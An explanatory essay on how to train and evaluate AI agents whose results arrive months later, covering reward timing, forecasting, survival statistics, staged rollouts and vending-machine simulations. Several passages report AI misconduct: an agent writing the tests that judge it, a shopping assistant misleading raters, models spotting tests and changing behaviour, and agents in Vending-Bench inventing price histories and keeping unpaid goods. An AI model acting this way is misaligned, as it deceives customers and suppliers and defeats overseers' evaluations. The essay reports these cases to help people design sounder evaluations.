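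They rank six ways of judging a step by how much the judgement depends on results. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the step would help her finish the task herself. The fourth and fifth use simulated results, and the sixth uses the real result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The two experiments conflict less than their recommendations do. The shopping assistant could change what the rater believed but not whether the television had 8K resolution, so it was safer to reward the later result. The programming agent wrote the tests that would later measure its success, so it could corrupt the later result. A developer choosing between foresight and hindsight should therefore ask whether the agent can more easily influence the rater's prediction or the later result.

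In many kinds of delegated work, an early reward can teach an agent the wrong behavior, and so can a reward based on a later outcome. A debt-collection agent trained on promises to pay may learn to extract promises that borrowers won't keep. An agent trained on the money recovered after a year might learn to frighten people into borrowing elsewhere to repay the debt. The recovered money is a real late outcome, but it leaves out harm that the delegator or the public cares about.

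A better-informed overseer could judge some cases correctly without hindsight. In the shopping experiment, the rater saw only as much of the product table as the customer did. A rater with the full table would have caught most of the false claims immediately. Giving the overseer more information works for latent faults, but even a perfectly informed overseer has to guess at open outcomes.

Developers who reward both steps and results need to make sure the steps don't outweigh the results. Suppose a collection agent earns 3 points for each promise to pay and 10 for the payment. It would earn more from four broken promises (12 points) than from a payment made without any promise. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), training on step rewards is certain to preserve the best behaviour only if, at every point, each action that is worse for the final outcome also leads to a lower total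 of step rewards. If the totals are tied, the agent can settle on the worse action.

Potential-based shaping is one way to meet this condition. The developer gives every situation a value and rewards the agent for changes in that value. A borrower's promise might raise the value by 3 points, but the agent loses those points if the promise lapses, so collecting promises that later lapse earns nothing overall. Liu and colleagues' credits work similarly, since the changes in predicted success over a whole run add up to the final result minus the first prediction. Both methods help spread a final reward over many steps, but the developer still has to wait for that reward.

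### Training on resolved forecasts

Developers can avoid the wait by training a model to predict events whose results are already known. They choose a question such as whether a law passed by June, set the forecast date to April, and hide everything published later. The model gives a probability, and they reward it according to what happened.

A common reward is one minus the Brier score, which is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

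(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when p equals q. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30. Exaggerating therefore reduces the model's reward, whereas it helped the shopping assistant.

Because the outcome of a single event can depend on luck, training programs usually compare several forecasts of the same event. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, which average 0.70. The program makes the reasoning behind the two higher forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the two lower ones less likely. The effects of luck tend to cancel out over thousands of events.

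Researchers showed in 2025 that the method works. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* trained a model to prefer whichever of two of its own forecasts was closer to the actual result. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* combined seven runs of a trained model and got a Brier score of 0.190, better than much larger models. The combined forecasts returned 10% in simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a small model on questions generated from daily news, and it matched a model with about 15 times as many parameters. The training also reduced the small model's false statements on a separate test of factual knowledge.

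In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 others written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179, and the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell by about half. A version of Qwen3 with seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211.

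Another language model with access to later news decided whether each event had happened. It made some mistakes, but it never saw the forecasts, so the model in training couldn't learn to cause mistakes in its own favour. Liang and colleagues rely on the same kind of independence in their simulated purchases.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that training on about 10,000 questions brought the open model gpt-oss-120b slightly ahead of the leading models. Afifi and colleagues trained their agent to research each question itself, using up to three web searches. Its Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost.

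A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is too small to show which forecaster is better. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The test was hard because it left out questions that traders considered nearly settled and hid the market price, which scored 0.189. With the price visible, the agents scored between 0.186 and 0.215. The clearest benefit of training was more accurate confidence, as the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies shrank by 31%.

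This method can't yet replace late rewards for most delegated work. A forecast about an election doesn't change the election, so the developer can compare any number of forecasts with the same recorded result. But a debt-collection call affects whether the borrower pays, and old records show only what happened after the call someone actually made, not what would have happened after a new agent's call.

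The forecasts also cover short periods, from 7 to 90 days in Afifi and colleagues' data and from days to several weeks in Turtel and colleagues'. Longer forecasts are difficult because, as with replays of old markets, the model's training data may include the outcome. A fair three-year forecast would need a model whose training data ends at least three years ago, and few people would still want to use a model that old.

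An agent can also learn from late results without further training. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents work through weeks of replayed events. After each simulated day, a program records what the agent committed to, how it turned out and how many false alarms the agent raised, then adds this record to the text the agent reads. A company replacing one model with another could give the new model a record like this.

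Another possibility is to train a forecaster on resolved events and reward the agent at once, based on the results the forecaster predicts for its work. But the agent could then learn to produce work that the forecaster overrates. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an accurate forecaster may predict that a plan will earn a high reward without revealing that the overseer would have rejected it.

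## Designing an evaluation for late outcomes

A company that buys a finished agent can choose which outcome to judge it by and what to compare it with, though it can't change how the developer trained it. The company also has to decide what to do in the months before that outcome is known. A hypothetical hotel chain, for example, signs about 1,000 small contracts a month with laundries, bakeries, plumbers and other suppliers. It is considering an agent that would compare offers, negotiate by email, draft each contract, and handle orders and complaints while the contract runs.

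### Before the first contract

The seller will probably advertise the prices its agent obtains, which the chain can see on the day of signing. But a very low price may come from a supplier who can't afford to deliver. The chain therefore judges the agent by a late outcome: a contract fails if, within twelve months of signing, the hotel has to replace the supplier or pay at least 10% more than agreed. The chain writes this definition down before it looks at any results, because someone who picks the measure afterwards can nearly always find one on which the agent did well. It also writes down in advance when it will count the failures and how large a difference would change its decision.

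A computer then assigns half of the suppliers at random to the agent and half to the staff who did the work before. Each contract stays in its original group, even if staff later take it over from the agent. Otherwise the agent would look better the more often it gave up on difficult suppliers.

For each contract, the chain records the group, the version of the language model, the instructions and software tools, the documents the agent had, the offers it rejected and any changes by staff. It has to record the version at every step, because a newer version may be handling complaints by the time a contract fails. The outcome should come from the chain's own payment and delivery records, since an agent that handles complaints could leave some of them out of its summaries.

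### How long to keep the records

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to keep the automatic logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the six-month minimum but delayed its start. The minimum will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses such as employment and credit assessment, which the National Law Review lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

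Many of the outcomes in earlier sections took longer than six months to appear:

| Work | Time until the result | Would a six-month log still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring with a retention model in Mexico | 90 days | Yes |
| Debt-collection calls in China | 1 year | No |
| Breast screening in Sweden | About 2 years | No |
| The watchdog's review of coverage denials | Almost 3 years | No |

The Act would not cover all of this work, and its requirement to keep logs for an "appropriate" period may oblige some users to keep them longer than six months. But a lender that kept logs for only six months would delete the record of a call before learning whether the borrower repaid.

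The hotel chain's agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the chain has to set its own retention period. Eighteen months per contract would cover the year of follow-up and leave time to investigate. Data protection law may require the chain to delete personal details sooner, but it can remove names and keep the contract number, the version and the outcome.

### Contracts that have not had time to fail

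Suppose that 2% of the contracts still in force fail each month. If the chain follows one agent's contracts for one month and an identical agent's for six, it will find that 2% of the first agent's contracts have failed and 11% (1 − 0.98⁶) of the second's. A seller could truthfully report 2% for a new version and 11% for the old one, although the only difference is how long the chain followed each version's contracts.

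This is called censoring, in which follow-up ends before some outcomes could occur. Waiting until every contract is a year old would solve it, but the chain can learn something sooner with the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to analyse survival. It calculates each month's risk from only the contracts followed through that month, then multiplies the monthly chances of surviving.

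In the table, the agent signed 500 contracts at the start of each of the past six months. The chain covers six months for the oldest contracts and one month for the newest.

| Month after signing | Contracts at risk | Failures | Share that failed | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 60 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 2,450 | 50 | 2.0% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 1,920 | 40 | 2.1% | 94.0% |
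| 4 | 1,410 | 27 | 1.9% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 922 | 18 | 2.0% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 452 | 9 | 2.0% | 88.6% |

Dividing all 204 failures by all 3,000 contracts gives 6.8%, which is too low for six months and too high for one. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is that 11.4% fail within six months, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. In symbols, if n contracts are at risk in month i and d of them fail, the share still in force after month t is

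S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

The estimate assumes that the newer contracts will fail at the same rates as the older ones. That would be wrong if the agent had changed in the meantime, or if hotel managers quietly ended contracts that were about to fail and the chain counted them as having left the study for unrelated reasons.

The curve also stops at six months. If the agent has accepted clauses that let suppliers raise prices after nine months, the table does not show it. Someone has to read the contracts to find a latent fault like that.

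### Correcting for delayed feedback

Online advertisers have a similar problem, because people often buy days after clicking on an advertisement. A program that learns from yesterday's clicks will underestimate sales from the newest advertisements if it assumes that anyone who hasn't bought yet never will. Advertisers correct for this by estimating separately whether a purchase will happen and how long it will take.

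The hotel chain can do the same with its old contracts. If 2% of the remaining contracts fail each month, about 22% fail within a year, and 27% of those failures appear in the first three months. If 5.9% of the agent's contracts have failed after three months, the chain divides 5.9% by 0.27 and predicts that about 22% will fail within the year.

It can also correct each contract individually. Let p be the chance of failure within a year and F the share of those failures that normally appear by the contract's present age. A contract that hasn't failed yet then has a remaining chance of

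p(1 − F) / (1 − pF).

For a three-month-old contract this is about 17%, so a training program would count it as 17% of a failure instead of zero.

The correction is wrong if the agent changes when failures occur. Suppose it negotiates introductory discounts that delay failures, so that only 15% of them appear in the first three months. The chain would see 3.3% of contracts fail in that time and predict 12% for the year, when the true figure is still 22%. At the Chinese lender, a correction based on the usual timing after human calls would have overestimated the final loss, because much of the money missing on day 5 after AI calls was only late.

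### An agent that goes on working

A surrogate index can miss later effects here because the agent keeps dealing with suppliers after the early measurements. The index in effect assumes that the agent leaves after the first month and the staff take over, as Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) explain in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*.

In an invented example, relations with each supplier are either good or strained. Each month, 5% of good relations become strained when staff are in charge, and 10% when the agent is. In both groups, 20% of strained relations recover each month. All relations start out good, so after one month 5% are strained in the staff group and 10% in the agent group.

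An index built from the staff's records would predict that this five-point gap shrinks to 0.2 points after a year, because relations that staff manage tend to return to their usual level. But if the agent stays in charge, 33% of its relations will be strained after a year, compared with 19% of the staff's.

Tran and colleagues instead use the short experiment to learn how each group moves from one state to another, then project both groups forward. The hotel chain would have to give the agent some existing suppliers, including strained ones, to learn how often it repairs a bad relationship. The method also assumes that the monthly rates of moving between states stay the same, and that a supplier's current state, "good" or "strained", covers everything about its past that matters for its future. A supplier who has forgiven three mistakes may not forgive a fourth, so two states are probably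 too few. The researchers tested their method on simulated data, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a real experiment that ran for years.

### Rare failures

The chain may worry most about a ruinous contract, such as one that makes it liable for a supplier's accidents. The table shows how many contracts the chain would need for an 80% chance of detecting that the agent doubles the usual rate of a given failure.

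| Usual rate | Contracts in each group | Time to sign them at 500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 12 days |
| 1% | 2,300 | 5 months |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 4 years |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 39 years |

The year of follow-up is additional. Precision depends mostly on the number of failures, and every row has roughly 20 failures in the staff group and about twice as many in the agent group.

An agent with no failures in n cases could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n. If it has handled 500 contracts without a ruinous one, its rate of ruinous contracts could be as high as about 0.6%. If the staff's rate is 0.1%, that would be six times as high.

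For failures this rare, the chain will learn more by looking for their causes. It can search all the agent's contracts for missing limits on liability and have lawyers re-examine a random sample in full.

### Staged release and stopping rules

The chain can limit its losses by giving the agent contracts worth about $5,000 at first and $50,000 later. If a failed contract costs a fifth of its value and the agent raises the yearly failure rate from 22% to 44%, each month's 500 contracts would cost the chain an extra $110,000 at the smaller size and $1.1 million at the larger.

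A staged release doesn't remove the wait, though. If the chain watched for a full year at each of four stages, the agent would be out of date long before the last one. If it moved on after a month, it would rely on early results, which are often too noisy to help. With 500 contracts in each group, the chain would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting that the agent had doubled first-month failures from 2% to 4%. And an agent that does well with small laundries may still do badly against a large supplier's lawyers.

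The chain should decide in advance which results would make it stop. If it checks ten times and uses the usual 5% significance threshold each time, it has about a 19% chance of a false alarm if the agent and staff are equally good. A common remedy is to stop early only if the difference is at least three standard errors. After a month, that would take about 29 failures in the agent group against 10 in the staff group. In 1989, researchers stopped two heart-rhythm drugs because of a difference in deaths of nearly four standard errors.

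The chain might accept weaker evidence for stopping the agent than for declaring it a success, because early gains often shrink. Sigerson and colleagues report that a new use of notification badges at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but later by only 2.5%. Stopping a trial early also tends to exaggerate the effect, because the trial is most likely to cross the stopping threshold when chance has inflated the measured difference.

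### Holding back part of the price

Construction clients often withhold a few percent of a builder's price until the period for repairing defects ends. The hotel chain could likewise pay the agent's seller $25 per contract at signing and another $15 after a year if the agent's failure rate was no more than two percentage points above the staff's.

This works much better with many contracts than with few. With 2,000 in each group, a seller whose agent was exactly as good as the staff would lose the second payment about 6% of the time. With 200 in each group, the same seller would lose it 31% of the time, and one whose agent was five points worse would still collect it about a quarter of the time. Sellers would raise their prices to cover that risk, and a small company might not be able to wait a year for its money.

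The payment also has to depend on the right outcome. The hotel chain should not release it just because no supplier has complained, particularly when the agent handles the complaints. Comparing randomly assigned groups also stops the seller from improving its figures by having the agent turn down difficult suppliers.

One advantage of a delayed payment is that it still works after the seller has replaced the agent, because the company that chose to sell the old version is still waiting for its money.

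### Forecasting the outcome

The chain could also include estimates from people or language models of each contract's chance of failing. Models have become much better at forecasting. In spring 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs on 99 questions. The programs trailed by 1.25 points per question (95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead), compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

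*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then narrowed to 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the four best individual forecasters were still human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another benchmark.

The chain would do better to combine forecasts from a few forecasters with good records than to ask everyone it can find. In the summer comparison, the ten best programs nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 programs trailed them by 12 points. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus combined each team's forecasts by taking the median.

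Skill at forecasting on Metaculus may not carry over to supplier contracts. The spring questions were about events that newspapers cover, such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries, and they were settled within months. Few people write about a hotel's laundry contract, and its outcome takes a year to learn. Experienced people can also be wrong, as recruiters in the Philippine trial were about AI interviews.

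The chain can test forecasters on 1,000 of its old contracts by hiding everything that happened after signing. This is safer than replaying old stock markets because a model is unlikely to have read the chain's private files, though it may remember news of a supplier's bankruptcy. A forecaster is useful only if its Brier score, the average squared error, is below about 0.17, which is the score for forecasting 22% on every contract.

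Passing shows only that a forecaster is accurate on contracts that staff negotiated. If suppliers are less likely to honour the assurances that the agent obtains, the forecasts for its contracts will be too optimistic. The forecaster should also work from the contract and the supplier's record, not from the agent's account of why it chose the supplier.

### Simulating a year in one run

A simulation can produce a year of consequences without a year of waiting. An early example is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. In one run, the agent wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided after about 18 simulated days to close the business. An evaluation that checked only whether the agent had placed the orders would have missed the mistake.

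The current version of Vending-Bench, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, scores agents by their bank balance after a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and ended with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

To make the simulated customers more realistic, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulation of 20 vending machines on a real company's records. The simulation reproduced total sales volume to within 0.7% over eight weeks of data that were not used to build it. But *AutoVend* assumes how customers react to price changes and does not check those assumptions against data. Four of the five agents tested earned less than a simple rule-based program. That result could change if real customers care more or less about price than the simulated ones, since setting prices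 is one of the agent's main tasks.

Another weakness is that models may notice they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says, citing Andon Labs, that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details of the original paper. The model suspected that suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints were part of the test, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes a Claude model that considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated. An evaluator can't easily tell how such a model would treat a real customer.

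The most useful result for the hotel chain may be how the agents earned their money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The final balance includes the gains from this deception, but a real supplier might sue or stop delivering. The chain could read the simulated negotiations and reject such an agent before it wrote to any real supplier.

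Real businesses have so far been harder for agents than the simulation. Petersson says Andon Labs' café in Stockholm lost money under a Gemini model and appeared to do better after the company switched to GPT-5.5. But Gemini had run the café during the unusual weeks of publicity after it opened, so the comparison isn't fair. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which scores AI-founded businesses on actual profit, lists a seller of funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503.

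The café's agent also repeated the selective labels mistake. When Andon Labs staff asked it to justify the opening hours, it replied that they were ideal because the café had no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

Andon Labs now combines the two approaches by copying a real business's history up to a chosen moment and simulating what follows. It tested each model 25 times on a listener's request that an AI-run radio station play a song associated with Nazi marches. Grok 4.3 played it in more than 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, but by the 3/n rule they might still do so up to about 12% of the time. Petersson reports that models were much less likely to notice the simulation, especially in the first few turns.

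The hotel chain could copy 25 real disputes with suppliers in the same way and see how each agent continues them. The chain would learn more about each agent's conduct over the next few messages than about whether the supplier would still be delivering a year later.

### When a new version replaces the agent

In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis noted that Google DeepMind had released its fourth model in seven weeks. The twelve-month results for contracts signed using the first of those models will not be available until autumn 2027. The chain could keep using one version for as long as the seller offers it, but it would miss any improvements in later ones.

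Newer versions of a model are usually more capable, but not at every task. Opus 5.5 ended Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $9,235, compared with $11,182 for its predecessor, Opus 5. The gap is smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5, so it may be due to chance. Petersson describes a larger drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which he attributes to Anthropic removing a part of the training meant to develop business skills.

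The results of retired versions still help the chain predict the next version's failure rate. Suppose five past versions had yearly failure rates of 24%, 19%, 22%, 17% and 23%. The average is 21%, and if the next version differs from the others about as much as they differ from each other, its rate will probably fall between 12% and 30%. Following more contracts from the old versions would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between versions. The range would be too narrow if the next version worked in a completely new way.

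Old failures are more directly useful as tests. If a retired version overlooked a clause on price increases, the chain can give the same documents to the new version and find out in minutes whether it repeats the mistake. This works for latent faults but not for open outcomes.

The chain can also randomly assign suppliers to the old and new versions for a month before switching. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that such short experiments might help separate the effects of individual updates within a long trial, though they list the problem as unsolved. Errors add up over a series of these comparisons. If each has a standard error of one point, four in a row have a combined standard error of two points, and they still cover only the first month.

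A small permanent control group avoids that build-up, because the hotel chain can compare every version of the agent directly with its staff. The chain could leave a random 10% of its contracts with staff, which would also keep a few people in practice in case the agent had to be withdrawn. Long comparisons are practical for at least some companies, since seven or more of the platforms in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop run some single-feature experiments for three months or longer.

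If each version lasted three months, the chain would have about 2,700 contracts from each version to compare with 300 from staff. After a year of follow-up, the margin of error would be about five percentage points for a single version and about 2.5 points for all the versions used in a year combined. The chain would therefore get a fairly precise answer about its policy of using agents, but a much rougher one about any single version, including the one then in use.
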